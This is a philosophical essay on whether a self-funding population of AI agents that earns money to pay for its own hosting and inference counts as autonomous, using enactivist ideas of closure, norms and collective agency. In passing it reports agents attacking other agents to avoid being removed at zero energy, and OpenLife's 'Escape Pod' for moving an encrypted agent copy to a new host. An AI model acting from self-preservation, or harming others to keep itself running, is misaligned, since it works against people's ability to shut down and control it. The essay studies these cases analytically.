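**A price rise** puts the agents under pressure but leaves them to choose how to respond. After the 25% rise, the 100 agents need another USD 75 a day. They could charge customers a little over 4% more, if the customers would stay, cut their own costs by 4%, or drop the jobs that use the most inference. The host raised the price but did not choose among these responses, so the rise is a good example of what Varela called a perturbation. The rise changes what the agents must do to survive, much as a drought does for a plant, but the host has not made survival the standard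 by raising the price.

The answer would change if the host targeted the price increase at particular kinds of work. Charging triple for legal translations and nothing extra for the rest would steer the agents away from legal work, and a host who adjusted such charges from week to week could keep redirecting what the agents do. A general increase can also come close to determining what they do if it is so large that only one response would save them.

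A host that shuts down servers for non-payment sets a limit that the agents actually run into. In OpenLife, the researchers set the limit themselves and then waived it. A limit that the operator can waive belongs under the third question, because the operator is deciding what counts as failure.

**A system prompt** is text that the operator places ahead of the rest of the model's input, usually to give the model a role and some rules. Most models will produce text without one, so it is often not an enabling condition. It resembles the thermostat setting in this respect and in how much it determines. Changing a sentence in the prompt may turn 100 translators into 100 sellers of advertising. An operator who uses the prompt to tell them to maximise profit or to satisfy every customer has also decided what counts as success.

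An operator who prompts a model uses the model's interpretation of the prompt, just as the customer uses the cash machine's wiring. Someone could object that the prompt does nothing until the model interprets it. Whitaker records a comparable point that Varela made about the genetic code. Three bases of DNA stand for an amino acid only because of chemical steps inside the cell, so the cell itself contains the interpretation. But nobody trained the cell to follow instructions, whereas developers train models to interpret prompts as the writer intended, and operators choose models that do so reliably.

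The prompt is a hard case because agents can write some of it. OpenLife's agents did, although the researchers also changed the agents' instructions during the run. Text that an agent wrote and can rewrite is hardly supplied from outside. An investigator has to ask who wrote each passage and who can alter it.

An instruction's content can also mislead. Suppose the operator's prompt reads "Keep yourself running, and choose your own work." This seems to grant the agents independence, but it is still the operator's instruction. To test its effect, one could delete it and see whether the agents still pay the rent. If they stopped, the norm would have been the operator's; if they continued, it would have another source, with the weights the obvious candidate.

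**Model weights** are the hardest of the five. The agents can't run without them, and they shape every output by determining how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. The developer also chose the standard by which training adjusted them, so Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint that ChatGPT's training error is wholly external to it applies here. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue more generally, in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, that any agency machines appear to have comes from outside and reflects the humans who made them.

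Shaping agents is different from controlling them. If origin alone determined whether agents were under outside control, these agents would be, no matter who paid for their electricity. But a company that releases weights for download can't alter the copies afterwards. It shaped the agents but no longer controls them, much like the parents of grown children. A company that sells inference by the call still has control, because it could replace the weights behind the service overnight and change how the agents behave without consulting them. The same weights can therefore reflect past influence under the first arrangement and present control under the second.

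A weaker version of Soto and Sonnenschein's claim still holds given this distinction. Even if nobody governs the agents now, a standard that someone else built into them did not arise from their own organisation. They would then lack intrinsic norms, which is a serious objection to calling them autonomous. But dependence on suppliers would not be the cause, so owning a power station would not fix the problem.

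Jonas's distinction between matter and form helps explain why prompts and weights are much harder cases than electricity and hardware. One kilowatt-hour is as good as another, and any large enough server will usually do, so these supplies are like the matter that passes through an organism. Prompts and weights are closer to the organism's form, because if somebody replaced all of them, it would be unclear whether the same agents were still there. It is also unclear whether they are supplies to the collective or parts of it, because that depends on where the collective's boundary lies.

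### When a supplier sets conditions

This sorting may seem naive about power, because calling electricity "merely enabling" overlooks that whoever controls it can use it to dictate what the agents translate. Suppose the host announces that it will shut the agents down unless they stop working for one of its competitors. The host is then using the same electricity supply as before to enforce an order. Anyone who controls an enabling supply can make such a threat, and the harder the supply is to replace, the more effective the threat is.

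Agents that can predict what will annoy their host may avoid the competitor's work even if the host never makes the announcement.

The announced threat is plainly a case of control, and the three questions identify it as one if they are asked about the condition as well as the electricity. The condition determines only part of what the agents do, since it excludes one customer and leaves the rest of their work alone. If the host instead demanded to approve every job, it would control nearly everything, and if it also graded the translations and cut off agents with low marks, it would be deciding what counts as success. By contrast, almost every supplier requires that its bill be paid, which leaves the agents to find their own way of paying it. Whether a supplier's conditions amount to control therefore depends on what they require.

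Silent obedience is harder to classify. If the agents turn down the competitor because of what they think the host wants, the host's wishes are already directing their work, and it seems unimportant that nobody wrote those wishes down. An investigator could test this by checking whether the agents behave differently after learning that the host's wishes have changed. If they do, the host has some control over them, whether or not it meant to.

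Suppose the host supplies electricity without setting any conditions, and the agents choose their work without regard to its preferences. The host could start giving orders tomorrow, but it doesn't control the work today, because having a power is different from using it. Otherwise, a farmer downstream of someone else's dam would already be taking orders about what to plant. The unused power may still be objectionable, especially to someone who cares about freedom from another's power, but it needs to be assessed separately.

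### Whether closure gives a system any direction

The third question assumes that a system can have a standard of its own, which a supplier might displace. Enactivists derive such standards from autonomy. They say that because a bacterium is closed and depends on its surroundings, it is directed at them and finds some things in them good and others bad. Villalobos and Ward agree that the bacterium is closed and dependent but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow.

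Their argument begins with something enactivists themselves emphasise. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Sensing and moving form a loop, and observers treat sensing as the start and moving as the end only for convenience. A loop without a start or an end has no direction. Since the loop runs through the surrounding water, the environment is just one more link in it, and nothing about the loop singles out that link as the one the others are aimed at. Maturana accepted the consequence that a living system, considered simply as a closed system in operation, has no inside or outside, and that observers draw the line between them.

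Enactivists can add that the bacterium's body makes it responsive to some features of the environment and not to others. Sugar becomes food because of the bacterium's metabolism. Villalobos and Ward answer that a candle flame keeps burning by interacting with oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. If neither closure nor selective interaction gives a system direction, enactivists need to explain why the combination should.

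The argument from the loop seems the weaker of these. In Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, closure consists of enabling relations, which leave out parts of the environment. The sun is outside a plant's network regardless of the observer, because the plant needs the sun but does nothing to enable it. This one-sided dependence is enough to distinguish inside from outside, but it does not show that the plant is directed at anything, because a flame depends on oxygen in the same way.

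The candle is harder to dismiss. An enactivist would probably appeal to adaptivity, since a flame that runs short of oxygen dwindles, while a bacterium that runs short of sugar changes how it swims. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but set it aside, so they have not refuted Di Paolo's proposal. They could still make the same demand of it, because adaptivity adds another loop that detects a trend and corrects it. A thermostat has a loop like that, and no one thinks a cold room is bad for the thermostat.

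Enactivists will rightly say that a bacterium, unlike a thermostat, keeps itself in existence by regulating itself. This is a large difference, but it is still disputed whether it creates a standard for the bacterium or only gives observers a good reason to speak as if there were one. Villalobos and Ward themselves leave open that enactivists could justify their view in some other way.

If they can't, the 100 agents might be free of all outside control, with suppliers who neither chose nor judged their work, and still have no more norms than a candle flame. This would do little to help a critic who argues from the agents' dependence. On Maturana's view, the structure of any system, whether a cell or a cash machine, determines how it behaves, so a system can't lose this kind of self-determination by needing a supplier. Having it is no achievement, though, because every system does.

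## Deciding where the collective ends

Anyone who lists a population's supplies is already assuming some answer about where the population ends. Hosting is a supply to the 100 agents only if the host is not part of the population. In the same way, the sugar that the liver releases into the blood is an outside supply to a muscle that burns it, but not to the whole person, because the liver is part of the person.

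The agents have no equivalent of a bacterium's membrane, but enactivists don't insist on one. Thompson and Stapleton (2009) point out in *Making Sense of Sense Making* that nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies don't produce a spatial boundary around themselves as a cell does, and that a system could be autonomous without one. Being scattered across data centres therefore doesn't disqualify the agents from being autonomous. Any boundary they have must come from how their activities depend on one another.

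### Finding a closed network

Di Paolo and Thompson describe how an investigator could find such a boundary. She chooses some processes, disturbs one of them and watches which others stop. If disturbing process A makes process B stop, she draws an arrow from A to B. In an operationally closed set, every process has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another.

When the list is long, the easiest method is elimination. The analyst crosses out every process that lacks an arrow in or an arrow out. Crossing out a process also removes its arrows, so the analyst repeats the check until there is nothing more to cross out. Whatever remains is closed.

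Di Paolo and Thompson use the example of a plant and the sun. A short list might contain sunshine, photosynthesis, leaf growth and the shade under the plant. Sunshine enables photosynthesis. Photosynthesis feeds leaf growth and happens in leaves, so the two enable each other. The leaves also cast the shade. We cross out sunshine because nothing the plant does keeps the sun shining, and we cross out the shade because nothing on the list depends on it. Photosynthesis and leaf growth remain, and they form a closed network even though the plant would die without sunlight.

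The result depends partly on the investigator, who decides what to list and may miss things. Di Paolo and Thompson accept this but deny that it makes closure arbitrary. If she finds more arrows, the network may be larger than she thought, but the loop she already found is still a loop.

She also has to decide how long to wait. The 100 agents have enough reserves to run for six days without income, so if she blocked their income for a weekend, she would wrongly conclude that nothing depended on it. If she waited a thousand years, everything would have stopped regardless of what she had disturbed. Three months is sensible here because it is much longer than the reserves last and much shorter than the life of a server.

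Read literally, the definition lets two separate organisms count as one. Two bacteria on opposite sides of the world each contain a closed network. If we put both networks into one set, every process in it still has an arrow in and an arrow out, so the set meets the definition. We can fix this by also requiring that there be a path along the arrows from any process in the set to any other. Mathematicians call such a network *strongly connected*. This condition fits Varela's intention that the processes of an autonomous system make up a unity.

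### Two versions of the same population

The table applies this method to the 100 agents. Each process has an arrow pointing to it from everything it needs. The table leaves out the AI company, which would get the same treatment as the host.

| Process | What it needs in version one | What it needs in version two |
|---|---|---|
| Work: the agents translate | Rental | Rental |
| Income: customers' money arrives | Work, demand | Work, demand |
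| Payment: the agents pay the host | Income | Income |
| Rental: the host runs servers for the agents | Payment, host's business | Payment, host's business |
| Host's business: staff run the data centre | Power generation | Power generation, payment |
| Power generation | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |
| Demand: people want translations | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

In version one, the host takes in USD 6 million a day and the agents pay USD 600 of that in rent, or 0.01%, so losing them would hardly affect its business. Power generation and demand have no incoming arrows, so we cross them out. The host's business then has no incoming arrow either, so we cross it out too. This leaves work, income, payment and rental, each enabling the next in a circle, and places the host outside the collective.

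The server rental still counts as part of the collective because the host would switch off these servers if the rent stopped, although the host's other business would continue. Similarly, how much light a plant catches depends on its leaves, but the sun shines regardless.

In version two, the host is a tiny company that takes in USD 800 a day, including the same USD 600 from the agents. It needs USD 700 a day to stay open, so it would close without them. An arrow now runs from the agents' payment to the host's business, so we can't cross the business out. The closed network grows to five processes, including the daily work of the host's staff.

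The agents run the same programs, serve the same customers and pay the same rent in both versions. If the tiny host signed another tenant worth USD 600 a day, it could survive without the agents and would drop out of the network, though no agent had changed. An arrow records what would happen if something stopped, so a change at either end can alter it. The boundary can also run through a company. If losing the agents would make a host dismiss its night shift but keep its day shift, only the night shift's work would belong to the network.

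Backups can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the agents rent from two hosts, either of which would be enough. Interrupting only one stops nothing, so she draws no arrow for either host, even though the agents need hosting. She should treat the two hosts as a single process and interrupt both at once.

### The boundary dilemma

Anyone who says that the agents are autonomous faces a dilemma about where to draw the collective's boundary. A narrow boundary leaves vital supplies outside, so the objection from dependence applies. If the boundary is wide enough to include the suppliers, the dependence becomes internal, but the collective then has human members. The autonomous thing would then be a partly human business rather than an AI collective.

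Under the narrow boundary, a collective can be closed even though it needs something vital from outside, just as a plant is closed though it needs sunlight. An objector could reply that a plant grows its own leaves, whereas the host's technicians repair the machines that the agents run on. This is a better objection. The defender can answer that the narrow network consists only of activities, so the machines aren't part of it. But this means that only a pattern of working, earning, paying and renting is closed, and the hardware is part of its surroundings. Unlike the sun, the host can also decide to stop providing what the collective needs. That difference doesn't affect closure, though it may matter a great deal to freedom from another's power.

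A defender might try to escape the dilemma by drawing the collective's boundary wherever it helps. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) discusses a similar move by Fred Cummins, using the kitten warmed by its mother. The kitten alone is not the source of its movement towards her, but if we treat kitten and mother as one system, the source is internal and the system meets all three conditions for agency. Tomczyk accepts that an observer's purposes partly determine which system is under study.

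If purposes were the only limit on membership, we could make any supplier a member, and there would be no point in asking about dependence. But the arrows also limit who can be a member. The mother keeps the kitten alive, but she would survive its death, so no arrow runs from the kitten to her survival. Likewise, nobody can add the giant host to the network in version one just because its electricity would be useful there.

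The wide boundary needs a different answer. Tomczyk argues that a group of people, or a person working closely with a device, can be an autonomous agent even though neither system is alive as a whole. But she thinks the living members enable these systems to meet the conditions for autonomous agency. For example, when someone uses a phone to solve a problem, the motive comes from the person. She leaves wholly artificial systems aside.

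If she is right, the network in version two might well be autonomous, but its autonomy might come from the technicians. One way to test this is to see who responds when the network is in trouble. If the host is about to close and its staff find new tenants while the agents just keep translating, the people are regulating the network. The agents would have a better claim to be regulating it if they noticed the danger and raised enough money to keep the host open.

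Perhaps the staff are not members. Tomczyk also discusses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications, not people. The table similarly lists the technicians' work but not the technicians, who would go on living if the host closed. John Mingers objected that Luhmann did not explain how communications arise from people's interactions. The objection applies here too, because a repair needs somebody to do it, and the network relies on human labour just as much when the people are left off the list.

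The procedure itself gives the defender a stronger reply. In version two, the circle of work, income, payment and rental is still there. Adding the host's business creates a larger closed network that contains the original one, much as a body contains cells that are closed networks themselves. The defender can therefore claim that the smaller network is autonomous in both versions, even though a larger, partly human one exists. However, even the smaller network is not purely artificial. A customer has to send the money and the host has to provide the server, so people take part in two of its four processes.

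### One collective or 100 dependents

So far we have treated the population as a single unit, but it might be 100 separate ones. Each agent could do its own work, earn its own income and pay its own rent, sharing nothing with the others except the provider they all rent from.

To find out where the collective ends, an investigator can cut every link between the agents. She blocks messages between them, divides their shared money equally and stops them from passing jobs to one another, but leaves each agent's server, model and customers alone. Then she sees what stops. The table gives three possible populations, each with the same total income and costs as the 100-agent example. All amounts are in US dollars.

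| How the agents are organised | What happens after she cuts the links | What the population was |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent finds, translates and bills its own jobs | All 100 go on taking in 18 a day and spending 15 | 100 separate dependents |
| 20 agents find customers, 60 translate, 20 check the work and send the bills | Nobody can complete a sale, and all 100 stop when the reserve runs out after six days | One collective |
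| Each works alone but they pool their money; half take in 26 a day and half take in 10 | The poorer 50 lose 5 a day each and stop after 18 days; the others carry on | 50 agents supporting 50 others |

The three populations' accounts would look the same before the cut, so we can't tell from the accounts which population we have. The third population also shows why the network has to be strongly connected. Its richer agents keep the poorer ones going but get nothing they need in return. If the agents took turns at being rich, as people in an insurance scheme do, each would need the others at some point in the year, and the pool would connect them into one network.

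It is important to cut the links rather than switch off the host, which would stop all 100 agents at once, but only because they share a supplier. Removing some of the agents is also more informative than switching off the host. *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism* (O’Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks, 2015) reports a similar experiment on ant colonies that were looking for a new home. The colonies evacuated the nest when the researchers removed ants from inside it, but withdrew into the nest when the removed ants came from the edge of the area where scouts were active.

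This is good evidence that a colony responds as a unit, but coordination doesn't prove that its members need one another. A hundred copies of a model might respond to the same bad news in the same way, and each could still function without the others.

OpenLife's agents built institutions that bear on this test. They adopted a "proof of life", devised by an agent called Sami, to distinguish an agent that runs itself from a person who prompts a model and passes off the output as an agent's. To pass, an agent needs a credential for getting through an authentication gateway by itself, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents. Each signer signs a *hash* of the agent's memory, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. Masumori and colleagues also describe an "Escape Pod". If an agent's host dies, the other agents must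 agree that it is dead before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere.

Nothing in Masumori and colleagues' account suggests that an agent would stop if it lost these links. The timer would still wake it, and the researchers' allowance would still arrive. They mention no host or customer that demands a signature, though signatures would become vital if hosts ever refused agents without them. The Escape Pod comes closer to passing, because a copy that can't move without the others' agreement depends on them, at least during the emergency. However, the paper reports no actual rescue.

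Messages from other agents also helped keep an agent active when it did little on its own initiative, but they affect how much the agent does, not whether it runs. Masumori and colleagues list peer recognition, budgets and platforms among the things an agent's operation depends on. Their evidence is far stronger for budgets than for peer recognition, and they do not claim that the system is closed.

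OpenLife would come closer to meeting a looser standard. Etxeberria, Ruiz-Mirazo and Damiano (2021), in *‘Inter-Identities’ in Life, Mind, and Society*, summarise work by Barandiaran and others that treats a collective identity as a recurrent, cohesive and coordinated network of communication. OpenLife's six agents posted thousands of messages in their group chat and settled into distinct roles, so they might well qualify. But friends who talk every day can also have a collective identity in this sense without depending on one another for survival.

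### Whether a group can be an agent

Even if the 100 agents need one another, the group might still not be an agent. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) applies the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity to groups. It reserves the term "collective agency" for a group that is an agent and whose members are also agents.

Stapleton and Froese found that in the groups of software agents built so far, neither the programs nor the groups distinguished themselves from their surroundings, and their goals did not come from a need to keep themselves going. They wrote this long before anyone built agents on large language models, but being more skilled does not resolve either problem. They think a group of programs could in principle succeed, but designers would have to get the programs to interact in such a way that a new agent emerged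 at the level of the group.

Stapleton and Froese add that if this happened but the individual programs still weren't agents, it would not count as collective agency. This doesn't threaten the claim that the population of 100 agents is autonomous, because a whole can be autonomous when its parts are not. A bacterium, for example, is autonomous although its molecules are not agents.

The difference between a flock and a colony is more useful here. In a well-known simulation, flocking emerges when each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre of the group. Stapleton and Froese think that a flock may count as an individual and probably moves itself more than its surroundings move it. But a flock has no norms. It exists only while the birds follow these rules, so it can't do badly and then correct itself.

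An ant colony's food stores and internal temperature are properties of the whole colony, and when they change, the ants adjust their behavior in ways that keep the colony alive. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, also make regulation central to their account of honeybee colonies. Stapleton and Froese place colonies between flocks, which are too loose, and bodies, which may control their cells so tightly that the cells are no longer agents. They conclude that collective agency is a coherent idea and comes in degrees.

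The 100 agents' reserve could work like a colony's food store if every agent cut its spending when the shared balance fell. A team of specialists without this response could pass the link test and still be more like a flock, because its members would need one another but nothing would correct the group when it was failing.

### Why closure is not enough

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a very simple computer can be operationally closed. Their example is a Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time and follows fixed rules about what to write.

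Villalobos and Dewhurst explain the argument with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air and the air affects the sensor, closing the circuit. They therefore count the air as part of the working system. A Turing machine closes its circuit through its tape in the same way, because what it writes affects what it later reads. The circuit would be open if the machine read from one tape and wrote on another. They treat the energy supply as an outside condition that enables the system to work.

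This kind of closure is easier to achieve than the kind Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure tests for. Warm air changes what the sensor does, but the sensor wouldn't stop working without it. If influence were enough to draw an arrow, the 100 agents' network would include their customers, whose orders depend on the agents' prices and affect those prices in turn. The network would soon include much of the internet.

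On the stricter test, the Turing machine's reading depends only weakly on its writing. The machine can't follow its rules for writing unless it reads, but if it stopped writing, it could often go on reading what was already on the tape.

Villalobos and Dewhurst know that enactivists will demand precariousness as well. They concede that people normally build computers so that the power stays on whether the computations are right or wrong. But they imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more, so that its computing and its energy supply depend on each other. They think this would give it some degree of precariousness, or something close, but they admit the example is not conclusive, partly because they have not dealt with norms or individuation.

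Their caution is reasonable. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a system can have closure without meeting other conditions relevant to agency, such as viability, or meet those conditions without having closure. This applies especially to systems that are host-dependent, engineered or collective, and the 100 agents are all three.

Still, a self-funding population is much like the imagined machine, with money in place of chemical energy. In version one, the rental is precarious because outside support alone would not keep it going. The host would shut down the agents' servers once the rent stopped. OpenLife's allowance, by contrast, kept its agents running whether or not they sold anything.

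## Checking whether earning compute is the collective's own activity

Two populations of 100 agents could each have costs of USD 1,500 a day and income of USD 1,800 a day, one from a foundation's gifts and the other from customers. If both populations did nothing for a month, the foundation's money would keep arriving but the customers' money would stop. Earning therefore differs from receiving a gift, because the income continues only while the agents do something.

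That alone doesn't show that the 100 agents are the ones earning the money. A well-placed vending machine can take in more than its rent and electricity cost, and the money would stop if the machine broke. But its owner chose the location, sets the prices and restocks the shelves, so we would normally say the owner earns the money. An investigator has to find out whether the agents are more like the machine or its owner. Interactional asymmetry, the condition that an agent adjusts the terms of its dealings with its surroundings, is meant to capture this difference.

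### Adjusting the terms of an exchange

In the equations that Barandiaran and colleagues use, an agent and its environment affect each other, but only the agent changes the terms on which they interact. A translator's next sentence depends on what the customer sent, and the customer's next message depends on the translation, so we can't tell from the messages alone which side is acting. But a translator who raises her price or stops accepting legal work changes the terms on which she deals with customers.

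Barandiaran and colleagues also considered a statistical test for which side's changes reliably come first and predict the other's. They rejected it because a dive and a fall from the same cliff differ for only a split second, so the test would need many nearly identical cases to detect the difference. A test like this could also mislead a researcher studying the 100 agents. Orders come before translations, so the researcher might conclude from a year of sales records that the customers drive everything, even if the agents chose the market and set the prices.

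The condition is fairly weak. An agent needs to adjust the terms only at certain times, and in an extreme case it may only be able to break off the exchange. An adjustment's effect also depends on circumstances outside the agent's control. If the diver made the same movements on flat ground, he would just hop forward. Similarly, a higher price brings in more money only if enough customers stay.

Markets complicate this because customers also adjust the terms, by haggling or going elsewhere. But a buyer and a seller can both be agents in the same sale, because the definition applies to one coupling at a time and doesn't require an agent to win every negotiation. Fluent haggling is poor evidence of agency. Cuffari and colleagues accept that a language model can keep up the structure of a conversation, but they deny that this makes it an autonomous participant.

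Another problem, which Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge, is that modellers can often choose what to treat as a condition of the exchange and what to treat as part of the agent's changing state. If software recalculates a price every second from the number of orders, one modeller could call the price a condition that the agents adjust, while another could include it in the agents' state, which would make the exchange symmetrical again. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that progress probably requires connecting asymmetry to norms. For the 100 agents, this means asking whether prices change in ways that help to keep the population running.

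Even then, it matters which part of the system makes the change. Barandiaran and colleagues argue in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on that whole. If the operator installs a script on the agents' own server to raise prices by 4% whenever the rent goes up, the increases are, on this view, no more the agents' activity than if the operator made them by hand. The same objection applies to Automaton's spending tiers unless the agents can revise them.

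### What the agents can change

The table sorts the conditions under which the 100 agents make their living. It assumes that the operator leaves business decisions to them.

| Condition | Can the agents change it? | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs they take | Yes | They can choose only from the jobs on offer |
| Prices they ask | Yes | Customers can go elsewhere |
| Waking interval | Yes, if they can edit the timer | An agent that sleeps too long misses orders |
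| Host and model | Partly | The new supplier has to accept them |
| Electricity tariffs and the price of inference | No | They can only use less |
| Marketplace account rules | No | They can comply or leave |

A condition can move from one group to the other, as the waking interval did in OpenLife. Masumori and colleagues report that they set the interval themselves at first and later let each agent rewrite it.

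Waking less often can save a substantial amount. Suppose each waking costs 3 cents. An agent that wakes every five minutes does so 288 times a day, which costs USD 8.64. Doubling the interval would save USD 4.32 per agent, or USD 432 a day for the whole population. If a 25% rise in costs would otherwise leave the population USD 75 a day short, this saving would more than cover the shortfall.

The agents don't need to control everything in the table. A gliding bird can't change the wind, and a self-employed translator can't change the price of electricity. But if the operator chose the jobs, set the prices and ran the timer, the agents would have almost nothing left to adjust, no matter how well they translated.

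### The kitten and the allowance

The kitten warmed by its mother gets something it needs, but it is not the agent of that exchange. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same of a patient during an operation, whose body sets the standard that the surgeon's work has to meet. Their table of cases also includes a cell that benefits when passive osmosis brings its internal sugar concentration into better balance, although the cell's organisation doesn't direct the process.

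An agent living on an allowance is at best in the kitten's position. OpenLife's researchers decided how much money arrived and when. Sami's book is different because nobody assigned it. The first sale came days after publication, but the delay doesn't matter, because a diver also does nothing more to cause his fall after pushing off. So sami has a reasonable claim to be the source of its dealings with readers. But those dealings paid for very little, and sami was still in the kitten's position in the exchange that kept it running.

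The contrast between allowances and earnings is sometimes less clear. A kitten that cries until its mother comes has done something to get warm. Likewise, an agent might persuade a donor to double its allowance. Persuading the donor could be the agent's own activity, but the money would still be a gift, so the agent wouldn't be supporting itself.

Conversely, if an operator finds every customer, negotiates every price and hands out the jobs, the population may cover all its costs but do little to arrange the sales that pay for them. This is worth checking because OpenLife's agents struggled with work nobody had assigned them. An investigator could ask the operator to stop selling for three months and see whether the agents look for customers themselves.

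She should test the whole agent, including its memory, because a model alone can't follow up on a price it set last week. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. If a population did remember its prices and find its own customers, their other objections, about individuality and norms, would still need answering.

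### Whether a zero balance is like starvation

Both OpenLife and Automaton try to give agents a norm by treating a zero balance as death. Masumori and colleagues call their version a budget-based metabolism and say it makes persistence normative. An agent can fail to persist, because it will stop if it spends too much.

The obvious objection is that an operator can easily change a number in a ledger, but a starving cell has physically run down, and no one can restore it by editing a record. According to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), an organism's structure starts to decay as soon as its metabolism stops, whereas an AI model is a pattern imposed on silicon that does not depend on that pattern. The paper argues from idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, but someone who rejects idealism can still accept the contrast.

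Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) press the objection further in *Glamour muscles*. They point out that a phone whose battery "dies" works fine after somebody charges it the next day. They also argue that giving a computer power only when it does something we want wouldn't train it to do anything, because computers aren't organised to act in order to get energy.

That last claim is too hasty for an agent that can read its balance and make a new plan. Masumori and colleagues describe OpenLife's agents responding to a tight budget by saving, waiting and changing strategy. But Beaulieu and Kriegman could reply that a device responds to a shortage only if its designers have made the shortage relevant to it. The agents could read their balance because people had built software to track it and report it to them.

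A defender's best reply to the ledger objection is that prices usually reflect real costs. Part of the USD 1,500 that the 100 agents spend each day pays for electricity, hardware wear and technicians' time. The operator can easily reset the agents' ledger, but somebody still has to pay the host about USD 45,000 to keep the agents running for another month.

The reply works better for some arrangements than for others. OpenLife's researchers both kept the ledger and paid the bills, so they could and did waive their own rule. An independent host has less freedom because it would go out of business if it never charged anyone. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement. Its self-copying programs run on Ethereum, a computer network shared by users around the world, where running any program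 requires payment in the network's currency. The programs earn this currency themselves to replicate. A well-wisher could still give them some, but would be giving away something scarce.

Prices don't track physical costs exactly, since a host may charge a large profit margin or give away free credit to attract customers. More importantly, agents that face real costs still differ from a starving cell. If they stop paying, the host loses money and switches off their servers, but their files don't decay. The reply shows that the agents face a real shortage, which is enough to make their continued activity depend on their income, but it doesn't show that anything in them runs down as a cell does.

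### Whose norm it is

Even if the shortage is real, keeping the balance above zero might be a standard that a programmer imposed. *A Matter of Time* warns against inferring a norm from stability, because a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurrent ways even though the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A population that keeps its balance positive might therefore be like the thermostat, whose standard comes from its designer.

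Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an individual can internalise a norm from outside, as people do with social norms. The individual then acts on the norm, succeeds or fails by it, and is affected by the result. They reject as a model of agency a system that *only* satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function somebody else has fixed. So the zero-balance rule could begin as a programmer's idea and later become the agents' own norm.

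To check whether earning compute is the collective's own activity, an investigator could make the ledger give a false picture of whether the rent is paid. She sets up two groups of agents and doesn't instruct either group to survive. For one group, she pays the host three months in advance but makes the ledger show a balance close to zero. For the other, the ledger shows plenty of money, but the rent is overdue and the host sends warnings to an inbox that the agents can read.

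If the agents are only tracking the operator's score, the first group will keep cutting its spending and the second will carry on as usual until the host shuts it down. If they have made staying in operation their own norm, the first group should gradually learn that the low number does no harm, and the second should find the warnings and raise money. An early mistake would prove little, because people misread bank statements too, but it matters whether the agents correct it.

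An existing experiment suggests that wording could spoil such a test. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a simulated grid where every move used energy and an agent at zero was removed. In one condition, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. The instructions did not tell them to survive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game and kept the same rule about removal at zero energy.

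This looks like evidence that GPT-4o was responding more to a story about death than to the consequences of reaching zero. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials under either description, and GPT-4.1 never attacked. The percentages are consistent with just six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one. "Game" was also an accurate description, since no model lost anything outside the simulation, so a test with real bills would be more informative.

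OpenLife had real bills, but its prompts make the results hard to interpret. The default instructions told each agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers deleted those lines and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world, which may have given them a role to play.

Even a clear result wouldn't persuade everyone. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of enactivism, which ties autonomy to metabolic self-production, from more permissive accounts that allow synthetic self-maintenance. Someone with the strong view could watch the second group discover its unpaid rent, find new customers and keep itself running, and still say that software without a metabolism has no norm of its own.

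### Money that stays inside the collective

Agents can also sell things to one another. One agent might pay another to check a translation, for example, and a busy population could produce impressive sales figures this way. Suppose the 100 agents trade USD 5,000 a day among themselves. They still need USD 1,500 from outside to pay their bill, because each internal payment takes from one member exactly what it gives another. The change in their combined reserve $B$ over a day is

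$$\Delta B = R_{\text{out}} - C_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the money they receive from outsiders and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the money they pay to outsiders. Internal trade cancels out. With no outside income, the reserve of USD 9,000 would last six days whether the agents traded USD 5,000 a day with one another or USD 50,000.

Internal trade can still help indirectly. If checking improves the translations, customers may pay more for them, which raises $R_{\text{out}}$. If one agent repairs software that the population would otherwise pay an engineer to fix, $C_{\text{out}}$ falls. Trade can also make things worse, because each exchange uses inference that someone outside has to supply.

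Drawing a wider boundary doesn't remove the need for outside money. Take the tiny host that receives USD 600 a day from the agents and USD 200 from other tenants, and spends USD 700. If we count it as a member, the agents' rent becomes an internal payment. The enlarged collective takes in USD 2,000 a day from outside, with USD 1,800 from the agents' customers and USD 200 from the other tenants. It spends USD 1,600, with USD 900 going to the agents' other costs and USD 700 to the host's costs. Its surplus of USD 400 is the agents' USD 300 plus the host's USD 100.

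### Needing customers

The agents' need for customers doesn't by itself show that customers are keeping them going the way the mother keeps the kitten going. A firm also closes if nobody buys from it, and a self-employed translator can't pay her rent without clients. The translator still runs her own business, because she finds the clients, agrees terms with them and replaces those who leave.

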